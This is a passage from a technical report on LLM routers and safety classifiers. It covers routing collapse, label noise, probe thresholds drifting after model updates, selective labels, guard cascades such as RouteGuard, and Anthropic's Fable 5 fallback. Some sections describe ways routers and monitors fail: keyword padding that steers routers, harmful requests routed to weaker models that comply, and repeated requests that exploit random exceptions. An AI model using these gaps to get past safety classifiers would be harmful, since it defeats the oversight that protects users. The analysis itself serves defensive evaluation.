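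The labels also depend on how "cheapest" is defined. The 26B model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so its median response time was 2.8 seconds, compared with 2.7 for the 4B model. The 4B model was the oracle choice for 14% of queries, but choosing it over the much better 26B model would have saved almost no time.

### Why the trained routers always chose the smallest model

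Garg and Sagtani trained three routers on 12,000 queries from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. The smallest model was the label for 79.3% of them, and the other three had 10.0%, 6.5% and 4.2%. All three routers sent nearly every test query to the smallest model. This is routing collapse. A router that always does this has an accuracy of 79.3%, but its recall is 100% for the smallest model and zero for the rest, so its macro-averaged recall is

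(100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%.

Collapse can be the best policy for a classifier trained for accuracy. The smallest model's label is 19 times as common as the largest's (79.3 / 4.2). Even if a query's wording were ten times as common among queries that need the largest model as among those that need the smallest, the smallest would still be the more probable label. The routers did just as well on random numbers as on real features of the queries, which confirms that their accuracy came from the label proportions.

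Class weighting makes errors on rare labels count more. With weights inversely proportional to each label's frequency, an error on a query that needs the largest model counts 19 times as much as an error on one the smallest model can handle.

| | Always smallest | Class-weighted router |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| Recall, 2B | 100% | 47.1% |
| Recall, 4B | 0% | 13.3% |
| Recall, 26B | 0% | 9.3% |
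| Recall, 31B | 0% | 54.8% |
| Macro-averaged recall | 25% | 31.1% |

Garg and Sagtani conclude that the task is learnable with the right objective. But random guessing would also have a macro-averaged recall of 25%, so the weighted router learned only a little. It also sent about 42% of all queries (52.9% of the 79.3%) to a larger model than the one in their label, which would eliminate much of the saving.

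The 79.3% figure applies only to the Alpaca labels. A table caption in the study gives it for all solvable queries, but the counts in the same table are 26,016 out of 42,879, or 60.7%. Even for Alpaca, the figure probably includes queries that no model solved. The smallest model got full marks on 66.4% of Alpaca queries and no model did on 13.4%, a total of 79.8%. Without the unsolved queries, the smallest model's share of the labels would be about 77%.

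Garg and Sagtani also say the judge's errors on MMLU made the collapse worse, but their router was trained only on Alpaca, so those errors could not have affected its training. They estimate the loss from collapse at 13 to 17 percentage points. The 13 is the difference between the judge's and exact match's estimates of the largest model's benefit on MMLU, so it doesn't measure what a better router would gain.

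Collapse can still do harm. In one MedQA example, the router sent a question about supplements for a five-day-old baby to the smallest model, which answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

In other settings, using a single model makes sense. *RouterWorld* (2026) found that several routers for multi-step tasks sent everything to the strongest model, which was both the most accurate and the most cost-efficient.

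### Labels that change when the models answer again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an oracle label based on one answer per model may depend on luck. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, tested this on 200 training queries from each of three datasets. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each query, and six models answered each paraphrase five times, giving 25 graded answers for each query and model.

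The best model for a query changed between samples for 97.0% of the science questions in GPQA, 66.5% of the reading-comprehension questions in DROP, and 64.5% of the competition problems in MATH-500. These rates probably overstate the share of wrong labels, because a single unusual sample can change which model is best. On DROP, a label from one sample still disagreed with the label from all 25 in 47.1% of cases.

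Their method, DARS, bases each label on all the samples. It gives each model the score

U = μ_q − λμ_c − βσ_q,

where μ_q and μ_c are the average quality and cost, and σ_q is the standard deviation of the quality. The last term penalizes models whose answers vary. Suppose β is 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, and ignore cost. A model that is right 24 times out of 25 scores 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.196 = 0.92, and one that is right 15 times scores 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.490 = 0.50. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the average determines the standard deviation, so among models that are usually right, the penalty just widens the gaps between them.

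DARS improved scores in 40 of 42 combinations of router, dataset and test, by about 0.018 on average, with most scores between 0.4 and 0.8. Both methods used the same queries, but DARS used up to 25 times as many answers. With the same number of answers, a developer could instead have labelled up to 25 times as many queries once each, which might have helped as much. Fewer answers may also be enough, since three versions with three answers each did nearly as well as the full set, and an adaptive scheme on GPQA needed an average of only 7.75 answers per model and query.

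The benefit of routing may be real even when labels are unstable. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled a benchmark of nine models using the majority result of ten answers. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, leaving about 93% of its lead over the best router. However, majority labels can still count lucky guesses as correct, because a model that consistently guesses the same option will be right every time on some questions.

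### When several models are right

If only accuracy matters, a query that several models answer correctly has no single right label, and choosing one of those models arbitrarily adds noise. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tie*, try to reduce this noise by checking which models do well on similar queries. Their method, CASLR, clusters the training queries by their embeddings and counts how many queries in each cluster each model answers correctly. In each query's label, models that fail the query get a probability of zero, and those that succeed share the probability through a softmax over their cluster scores. An encoder then learns to reproduce these soft labels.

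For example, suppose two models both answer a query correctly, and the first is right on 80% of the queries in its cluster and the second on 60%. If these shares are the scores, the models get probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. But the published formula uses counts. In a cluster of 100 queries, the scores would be 80 and 60, and the first model would get a probability of more than 0.99999999, which is effectively a hard label. The experiments may therefore have used scaled scores.

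| Method, with a pool of five models | Average accuracy on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| CASLR, soft labels | 79.79% |
| Best model for each dataset | 78.82% |
| Linear classifier | 78.13% |
| Best single model | 77.23% |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.90% |
| CASLR, hard labels | 71.30% |

The router trained on soft labels was 8.5 points more accurate than the one trained on hard labels, but the hard-label router was worse than always using the best single model. The soft-label router beat that model by 2.6 points. It beat choosing the best model for each dataset by only one point, although a real router would not be told which dataset a query came from. The experiment doesn't include cost, so it shows that soft labels can help a router find an accurate model, but not that they help it find the cheapest adequate one.

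### Routing by topic instead of difficulty

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested whether three routers from *RouteLLM* and two commercial ones from Amazon recognise easy queries. The table shows the percentage of each kind of query that went to the stronger model.

| Router | Simple arithmetic | Simple code | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
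| BERT | 98 | 100 | 45 | 8 |
| Llama 3 | 100 | 92 | 55 | 48 |
| Amazon, Meta models | 70 | 32 | 75 | 69 |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 64 | 30 | 70 | 10 |

The *RouteLLM* routers sent almost every sum and simple coding task to the stronger model, including questions like "Calculate 15 − 62". They seem to have learned to treat all maths and code as hard. Adding maths or coding keywords to other queries that had gone to the weaker model moved an average of 98% of them to the stronger one. A user could add such keywords to get the more expensive model almost every time.

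These percentages depend on the threshold. Moving it within 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of MT Bench's maths questions going to the stronger model from 100% to zero, but also sent more queries on other subjects to the weaker one. A single threshold therefore can't correct a router that ranks queries mainly by topic.

A query's topic is still a useful clue to which model it needs. In Garg and Sagtani's data, the largest model beat the smallest by about 40 points on medical questions, scored by exact match, but by only 5.5 points on ordinary chat, graded by the judge. A pharmacy that sent all its medical questions to a larger model would probably get much of the benefit of routing.

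Routers can send harmful requests to a model that is less likely to refuse them, a risk that averages of cost and quality leave out. In tests, two of the *RouteLLM* routers sent at least 92% of harmful requests to the weaker model. When that model was Mistral-7B, it complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all of the plainly worded ones. The risk depends on the pair of models, since a cheaper model with good safety training might refuse just as often as the stronger one.

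### Microsoft's router for agents that use tools

An agent often acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things like look up a share price or place an order. A small mistake can matter more in a tool call than in a chat. If the agent writes "Sell" instead of "Buy", the order does the opposite of what the user asked. *Switchcraft*, by Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, describes a Microsoft router built for these calls.

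They ran queries from five public datasets through eight models and compared each tool call with a reference call. An existing checker accepted only 35% of GPT-5.3-chat's calls, because it rejected harmless differences such as a list in another order or an omitted default value. Their own checker accepted 86%. Many labels from the existing checker would have marked an adequate model as inadequate. The new checker may sometimes mark an inadequate model as adequate, because it accepts longer text values if their embeddings are similar enough.

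Switchcraft is a small encoder with 66 million parameters that estimates each model's probability of making the correct call. It picks the cheapest model with a probability of at least 50%, or the model with the highest probability if none reaches 50%. It uses costs measured on the training queries because list prices don't reliably predict the cost per query. For example, Qwen-3.5-9B's prices per token are no higher than GPT-5-nano's, but it costs about 10% more per query.

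| | Accuracy | Cost per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 89.39% | $960 |
| Switchcraft, chosen training run | 82.94% | $680 |
| GPT-5.3-chat, best single model | 82.29% | $4,310 |
| Switchcraft, mean of 20 runs | 81.89% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, cheapest single model | 79.15% | $190 |

The main result is the 84% saving compared with GPT-5.3-chat. The evidence doesn't show that the router is more accurate, since the average training run was slightly worse than GPT-5.3-chat. PGR is a poor measure here because the two single models perform so similarly. With them as the weak and strong models, PGR is 1.21 for the chosen run but 0.87 for the average one.

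Randomly splitting queries between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.3-chat at the same cost as Switchcraft would give an accuracy of about 79.5%. Switchcraft's average run is roughly 2.4 points better, so the router learns something useful about individual queries. This gain depends on training with similar data. In a test with an earlier set of models, a router of the same design trained on chat data was 5.3 points less accurate than Switchcraft. The test queries came from the same datasets as the training queries, so accuracy could be lower for a company with different tools.

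The 50% rule may be too lenient for important actions. If GPT-5-nano has a 55% chance of making the right call and GPT-5.3-chat has a 98% chance, Switchcraft would choose GPT-5-nano and save about 0.4 cents at average costs. But the better model is worth using if a correct call is worth more than about one cent (the 0.41-cent saving divided by the 0.43 difference in probability), as a correct share order almost certainly is.

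### Are learned routers better than simple ones?

The obvious baseline is k-nearest neighbours (kNN). The router averages each model's grades and costs on the k past queries most similar to the new one, then applies the same objective as before. Li found that a well-tuned kNN router matched and often beat more complex routers. Li's explanation is that similar queries tend to suit the same models.

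Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested this more broadly, with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. kNN averaged 76.95% accuracy across the benchmarks, just behind the best method's 77.01%. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by only 0.22 points on average, but the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The pattern was similar when the evaluation also included cost.

They suggest that routers mainly learn which models are strong overall, which is easy to learn with any method. On the benchmark with nine models, 14% of queries had at most three models that answered correctly. These queries accounted for about 65% of the gap to the oracle, because the generally strong models often failed on them. Using roughly ten times as much training data, larger encoders and full fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points. The query text may not contain enough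 information, so Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the router the beginning of each model's answer.

*How to Choose the Right LLM?* (Riano and Fang, 2025) compares methods for ranking 1,131 models for each query. A method that averaged a judge's grades on similar queries scored 0.452 on a standard ranking measure, while two neural networks trained to predict the top-graded model scored 0.397 and 0.386. The judge had only three grades, so many models probably tied for first place, which would make the networks' training labels partly arbitrary. A method based on the similarity between the query and each model's past answers did best, with 0.551. Riano and Fang tuned all the methods on the same 342 queries they used to compute these scores, so the scores are probably too high.

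The evidence favours starting with the best single model and kNN, and using a more complex router only if it clearly beats both on the service's own queries at the same cost. Simple methods aren't always better, though. Nearest neighbours did worse than the best single model in Lu, Ji and colleagues' comparison, and Agarwal and colleagues found that similarity-based routing didn't improve on their trained encoder.

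When we compare many routers, the cheapest one that passes a test may have passed by luck. Suppose the pharmacy allows an error rate of up to 30%, and a router's true rate is 31%. On 200 test queries, that router has about a 41% chance of passing. If ten such routers make independent errors, at least one is almost certain to pass.

In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using stored model answers from 19 groups of tasks. Each router had to keep its error below a limit and answer at least a minimum share of queries. When they chose the cheapest router that met both requirements on one sample, it broke at least one of them on new data in 32.2% of cases. Requiring routers to beat both requirements by ten percentage points reduced the failure rate to 1.8%. A router still qualified in 86% of cases, compared with 92% without the margin.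 A method that also accounted for sampling error reduced failures to 0.7%, but the routers it chose cost more to run.

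## What breaks when the surrounding system changes

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant has a safety classifier whose raw scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of these prompts. The pharmacy then updates the assistant's language model, and every score rises by 1.3. The same threshold now flags any harmless prompt whose old score was at least 1.026, which is about 15% of them.

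The AUROC stays the same, because the harmful prompts' scores also rise by 1.3 and every pair of prompts keeps its order. A developer who checked only the AUROC would therefore miss the change. If the harmful prompts originally averaged 2.5 with the same spread, the AUROC would be 0.96 before and after the update, while recall would rise from 57% to 93%. If every score fell by 1.3 instead, the AUROC would still be 0.96, but the false-positive rate would drop to 0.01% and recall to 13%.

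### Frozen probes after a model update

In November 2026, Shire and Kim published measurements of this effect in real models. They trained linear probes on one version of a language model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version's activations. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second dataset, making 18 cases. They counted a case as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved.

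| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Seven, mostly from a base model to its chat version | Nine, to newer chat versions or through later training steps |
| Input to the model | Plain prompt | Mostly the model's own chat format |
| Rate at least doubled | 8 of 9 cases | 2 of 9 cases |
| Rate at least halved | 0 | 1 |

The next table gives examples from both phases.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall | AUROC |
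|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from 15.12 / 1.01.) If 100 in a million requests were harmful, this update would raise the number of correct flags from 40 to 79 and the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000. The AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases.

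The two phases differ in both the kind of update and the input format, so either or both could explain the difference in their counts. Phase 2 is closer to normal use, since few services give customers a base model. Six of its updates left the input format unchanged, and only one of these damaged the false-positive rate. That update, in the last row of the table, also changed the model's configuration. The counts also depend on the target rate. With a threshold set for 5%, only five of the ten rates that had doubled still did.

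### Checking and resetting the threshold without new labels

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, treats a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases meets either criterion. In Duan's tests, however, 43 to 54% of probes lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning, compared with about 2% after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC losses of 0.08 to 0.10 for one small model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. A large fall in AUROC therefore indicates real damage, but the threshold may have stopped working even if AUROC is stable.

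A better check uses the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T. The developer scores them with the old and new models and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each set of scores. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate changes by a factor of

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. In the opening example, G is about 15. A wider spread can also cause damage: if the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation grew to 1.3, G would be 3.7.

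Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of Phase 1 cases and model layers. The last check in the table is a general statistical test for any difference between the old and new scores.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| G at least 2 or at most 0.5 | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
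| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The developer can fix this by scoring the stored harmless prompts with the new model and setting a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine Phase 1 cases, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is less precise than these averages. With 1,000 prompts, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. The stored prompts also have to resemble the service's current traffic.

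Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the largest change, resetting it left recall at 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update. Duan found that harmfulness probes lost a median of 10 points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Retraining a probe on the new activations usually recovered almost all of the lost AUROC, so the new activations still contained the information the probe needed. Duan also repaired probes by using unlabelled prompts to map the new activations back to the old ones. When Shire and Kim tried this, it preserved the AUROC, but one version of the mapping left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine Phase 1 cases, so the threshold still needs checking after such a repair.

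Shire and Kim registered many of their predictions in advance, as dated entries in their own repository. A registered rule also selected the Phase 2 updates before any evaluation scores existed for them. One registered prediction was that changes in the mean and standard deviation would explain most changes in the false-positive rate. This prediction held, and the explanation was accurate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 Phase 2 combinations of update and layer. But the rate had barely moved in most of those combinations, and in the 22 where it had moved more, the explanation was that accurate 77.3% of the time. The counts of damaged cases, the rise to 15.12%, the results for G and the success of the reset were not registered predictions, so they deserve somewhat less confidence.

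### Why text classifiers are less exposed

A probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, with weights w. If an update shifts the average activations of harmless prompts by d, their average score shifts by

w · d = ‖w‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and d. Even a shift almost at right angles to w can move the scores a long way if it is large enough. When Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a safety dataset, the shift had a length of 51 and a cosine of 0.041, which moves the average score by about 2.1‖w‖. The same amount of training on general instructions gave a length of 29 and a cosine of −0.0013, a movement of only 0.04‖w‖. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after the general training.

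A separate guard model reads text, so it gives the same prompt the same score whichever model the assistant uses. Updating the assistant's model can affect the guard only by changing the answers it checks. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary answers and 1% of answers that contain an overdose warning. If a new model includes such warnings in 50% of its answers instead of 10%, the guard's false-positive rate rises from 0.19% to 0.55%. A new model can also affect a hallucination detector that reads text, because the model may make different kinds of errors from the ones in the detector's training data.

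### Outcomes that nobody observes

To check whether a classifier still works, a developer needs to compare its decisions with what would otherwise have happened. But when a safety classifier blocks a request, the assistant writes no answer to judge, and when a router sends a query to the small model, the developer doesn't see how well the large one would have done. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them.

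Retraining a classifier only on cases with observed outcomes can make it worse. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a model at the payments company Stripe that blocked suspected fraud. A year later, a new model trained in the same way did much worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the first model's blocking, which had removed many fraudulent payments from the data, rather than to criminals changing tactics. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which every accepted example is positive. Training on those examples pushes the model's only weight to its maximum because the data contain no negative examples.

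Random exceptions solve the problem. The system occasionally takes a path it wouldn't have chosen, and records the probability q_i of observing each outcome y_i. The average outcome over N queries is then estimated by

(1/N) Σ O_i y_i / q_i,

where O_i is 1 if the outcome was observed and 0 otherwise. Over many random draws, O_i averages q_i, so each term averages y_i and the estimate is unbiased. This works only if every q_i is known and greater than zero.

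Suppose the pharmacy wants to know how often its large model would answer adequately if it received all 10,000 queries. The router initially assigns 8,000 of them to the small model and 2,000 to the large one, then randomly switches 5% of queries to the other model.

| Router's preference | Queries | Answered by the large model | Adequate | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8,000 | 400 | 380 | 1 / 0.05 | 7,600 |
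| Large model | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,520 | 1 / 0.95 | 1,600 |

The weighted estimate is 9,200 / 10,000 = 92%. The unweighted average of the large model's observed answers is only 1,900 / 2,300 = 83%, because the router mostly sends it hard queries. The weighted estimate is noisier because each of the 380 adequate answers in the first row represents 20 queries.

A router can also learn from partial feedback of this kind. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a router that saw only the chosen model's result for each query. It averaged 73.6% on familiar tasks, against 65.4% for the best of two routers trained on every model's results. That advantage presumably comes from other differences in design, because missing information can't explain it. Training the same router once with full results and once with partial results would show how much the missing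 results lower its score.

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router that keeps learning in use. It gives a bonus to models whose quality is uncertain and gradually reduces the weight of old results, so a result from 1,000 requests ago has 5% of its original weight. The router took about 142 requests to learn where a new model fit. However, it always picks the highest-scoring model instead of choosing at random, so its records don't supply the probabilities that the formula needs.

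### Why harmful requests need a different method

Stripe could let 5% of blocked payments through because a fraudulent payment has a known, limited cost. Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for that cost and spending most of it on payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain. Nobody can set a comparable budget for answers that help someone take an overdose or make a weapon. Also, if the assistant randomly answered 5% of blocked requests, an attacker who repeated a request 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer.

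The pharmacy could restrict the exceptions to low-risk categories, but the estimate would then cover only those categories. For the rest, reviewers can label the blocked prompts, or the developer can generate the missing answers in a closed test system without sending them to the user. If privacy rules prevent anyone from reading prompts, a second model can predict whether the guard was right, but this is only a rough substitute for human review.

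Randomly auditing messages that the classifier passed is much safer, because it lets no additional messages through. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that passes low-scoring posts and sends the rest to human reviewers. People also label a sample of the passed posts, and the developers estimate the miss rate by weighting each label by the inverse of the post's probability of being audited.

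They used six months of these records to compare ways of maintaining the classifier. When the lower-scoring half of posts was allowed through, a classifier that was never retrained missed an average of 21.7% of the low-quality posts. Monthly retraining on a random sample reduced this to 17.7%, and on a sample that also emphasised recent and uncertain posts, to 13.3%. Some of the improvement may come from having more training data rather than newer data. Retraining on examples that the classifier seemed to have got wrong did much worse, missing 71.9% in the final month.

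Audits are less informative when harmful messages are rare. If the pharmacy checked 10,000 of a million passed messages and found two harmful ones, it would estimate 200 misses, but the 95% interval would run from about 24 to 720.

### Which labels go out of date

A label can also become wrong even if the text it describes stays the same. The table shows the work each kind of change requires.

| Change | Relabel | Retrain | Recalibrate |
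|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the assistant's model | A sample of its answers; prompt labels remain valid | Probes whose recall is too low after a reset | Thresholds for probes and for classifiers that check answers |
| New price for a model in the router's pool | Oracle labels, using stored grades | Only routers trained on oracle labels | Costs in the routing rule |
| New model in the router's pool | Its answers to a sample of stored queries, then the oracle labels | The new model's part of the router, or the whole router if it has a single softmax | The balance between quality and cost |
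| New intent | Similar queries in the out-of-scope class and neighbouring classes | Routers with a classification head | Threshold for rejecting queries |
| Revised safety policy | Training and test examples that the changed rules affect | Guards with a fixed policy | Thresholds for all guards that apply the policy |

In the pharmacy's three-model example, following the oracle labels for the parcel, ibuprofen and kidney questions costs 26 units. If a new model costs 3 units per question and answers all three adequately, the last two labels become wrong, and correcting them would reduce the total to 7. The old models' grades remain valid, so only the new model has to answer the stored queries. If a provider changes an existing model without announcing it, that model's grades also go out of date. Regularly repeating a fixed set of queries would help detect such changes.

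How much retraining a new model requires depends on the router's design. In CASLR, by Lu and colleagues, a new model changes the soft labels and the classifier, which has one output per model. A router that predicts each model's quality separately needs less retraining. *Federate the Router* (2026) adds an output for the new model and trains only that output, using the model's results on 10% of the prompts. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) reports that its router needed no retraining and could use a new model well after 16 observed results.

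Another approach is to label queries without referring to any model. *RouteAlign* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes each query by its difficulty and the abilities it requires. These descriptions stay valid when the pool changes, and the developer only has to measure how well the new model does on each kind of query. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) instead relies on written descriptions of the models. Avoiding retraining can still reduce accuracy: after three models in its pool were replaced, the old router scored 54.0%, compared with 60.6% for one trained on the new pool.

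A new intent mainly affects queries that the router used to reject. Suppose the pharmacy starts offering vaccinations. Its training data may contain "Can I get a flu jab on Saturday?" with the label "out of scope". If that label stays, the router will learn to reject queries about the new service. A nearest-neighbour router needs only corrected labels and some new examples, whereas a classifier with a softmax needs another output and more training. In both cases, the developer should test the rejection threshold again, because some queries that used to be far from every class are now close to one.

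Revising a safety policy can reverse labels in the same way. If the pharmacy decides to flag all questions about dangerous amounts of a drug, "How many paracetamol tablets is too many?" changes from allowed to harmful. Lowering the threshold until the old classifier flags this question would also flag every unrelated message with the same score or higher. A guard with a fixed policy therefore needs retraining, and even one that reads the policy at run time needs a new test. Replacing a guard with its next release can also change the policy. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because both the model and the hazard categories had changed.

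The test set needs the same corrections as the training data. Suppose it contains 1,000 messages labelled harmless, and the new policy prohibits 20 of them. A classifier that followed the new policy perfectly would appear to have a false-positive rate of 2%, and a developer with a 1% limit would reject it.

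## Chained classifiers and the Claude Fable 5 fallback

A good request to the pharmacy's assistant can fail at three points. The intent router can send it to the wrong place, the safety classifier can block it, and the hallucination detector can reject a sound answer. Suppose the router is right 95% of the time, the safety classifier passes 99% of harmless requests and the detector passes 95% of sound answers. If their errors are independent, the share of good requests that come through intact is

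0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.893,

or about 89%. The least accurate classifiers account for most of the loss. Cutting the safety classifier's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share only to 90.2%, while a router that was right 99% of the time would raise it to 93.1%.

### When errors fall on the same requests

Real errors are rarely independent, because an oddly worded message tends to be hard for every classifier. If the classifiers' errors overlapped as much as possible, 95% of good requests would get through. If no two classifiers made an error on the same request, 89.0% would. The 89.3% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case.

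The average can still hide a group of customers who get very poor service. In this invented example, a tenth of customers write in a way that all three classifiers find difficult:

| | Difficult tenth | Everyone else | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router is right | 68% | 98% | 95% |
| Safety classifier passes the request | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| Detector passes the answer | 68% | 98% | 95% |
| Request comes through intact | 42% | 96% | 91% |

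The overall share is slightly higher than with independent errors, but most of the difficult group's requests fail.

Correlation has the opposite effect on harmful requests, which have to get past every check. If two guards each miss 10% of harmful requests, 1% get past both when the guards' errors are independent, and 10% do when they miss the same ones. So a second guard helps most when its mistakes differ from the first's, as was the case for the probe and the separate classifier in Anthropic's cascade.

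Multiplying the rates also assumes that each classifier receives the kind of input its developer tested it on. The detector's 95% probably comes from answers based on the right documents, and the rate may differ after a routing error. The safest way to measure the combined rate is to send good requests through the whole system and count how many get through without a classifier error.

### RouteGuard and its five specialists

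A chain can also consist entirely of safety classifiers. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, May 2026) describes RouteGuard, in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five small guards. The guards cover AI agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. Each guard is a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, trained to list the violations in its own area or write "none". The router, which is a larger Qwen3Guard in the best versions of RouteGuard, can also choose no guard, in which case the system treats the conversation as safe.

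This design lowers both recall and the false-positive rate, because a conversation is flagged only if the router sends it to a guard and the guard flags it. If the router sends 95% of harmful conversations to the right guard and the guard flags 95% of those, recall is about 90%. If the router wrongly sends 10% of harmless conversations to a guard and the guards flag 20% of those, the false-positive rate is 2%.

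To train and test the system, Mo and colleagues merged 32,460 samples from nine datasets into GuardZoo. The original datasets had incompatible categories, so three language models from different companies relabelled every sample using a single list of 15 categories. The models agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 samples, and those labels were kept. People chose the labels for the other 12,327. Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, but models alone labelled 62% of it, and any mistake that all three shared would have remained in the data. About half of the samples are unsafe, and 35% of those fall under more than one category.

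The table shows results on test samples from seven of the datasets and on two datasets held out of training. Accuracy is for the safe/unsafe classification, and category F1 is the macro average over the 15 categories, computed only on unsafe samples. All the systems were trained on GuardZoo.

| System | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Category F1, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new datasets | Category F1, new datasets |
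|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0% | 70.5 | 81.5% | 19.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 88.2% | 68.8 | 84.8% | 28.9 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.2% | 71.0 | 87.1% | 30.4 |
| RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 86.3% | 67.8 | – | – |
| Same five guards, nearest-neighbour router | 71.3% | 48.6 | 79.5% | 17.0 |

On familiar data, splitting the work among specialists made almost no difference. RouteGuard was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than a single Qwen3Guard-8B, a difference of about ten samples out of roughly 5,160. Training on GuardZoo's labels mattered far more, as Qwen3Guard-8B's category F1 was only 26.6 before that training. The router also limits the whole system's accuracy, which ranged from 71% to 89% when different routers chose among the same five guards.

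RouteGuard has a clearer lead on the new datasets because it wrongly flags fewer safe samples. Its F1 for unsafe samples was 66.3, against 66.1 for Llama Guard 3. Together with the accuracy figures, these scores imply that RouteGuard caught about 140 fewer unsafe samples and wrongly flagged about 300 fewer safe ones. This is to be expected from a system that flags a sample only when two models agree.

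The specialists had their largest advantage on agents' actions, where the small guard scored 94.4 and a single guard of the same size scored 80.6. Neither new dataset consists of agent logs, so it is unclear whether the specialists would keep that advantage on unfamiliar logs.

Mo and colleagues also argue that specialist guards make a system easier to extend. When they added a new area of risk, they trained one new guard, left the others unchanged and updated the router using 20% of the data from all areas. Single guards trained on one area after another got worse at identifying categories. The comparison may favour RouteGuard, because its router was retrained on old examples while the single guards apparently were not.

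### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026, combines a safety classifier with a model router. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

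Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags and counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% rate per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request. The rate was much higher for biologists because the classifiers sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus.

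Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. One reason was that missing a harmful request could have severe consequences. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Another reason was that harmless and harmful work can look alike. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

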